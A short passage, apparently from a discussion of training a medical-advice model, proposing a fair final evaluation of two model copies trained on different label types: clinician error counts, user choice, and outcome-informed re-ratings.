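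The final test should not favour either kind of label. Clinicians who supplied no training labels could count the medical errors in new replies. New users could choose between the two copies, and some of them could rate the advice again once they know how it turned out. If the copies do equally well on all of these measures, the company should go back to the single question and spend the savings on more pairs.
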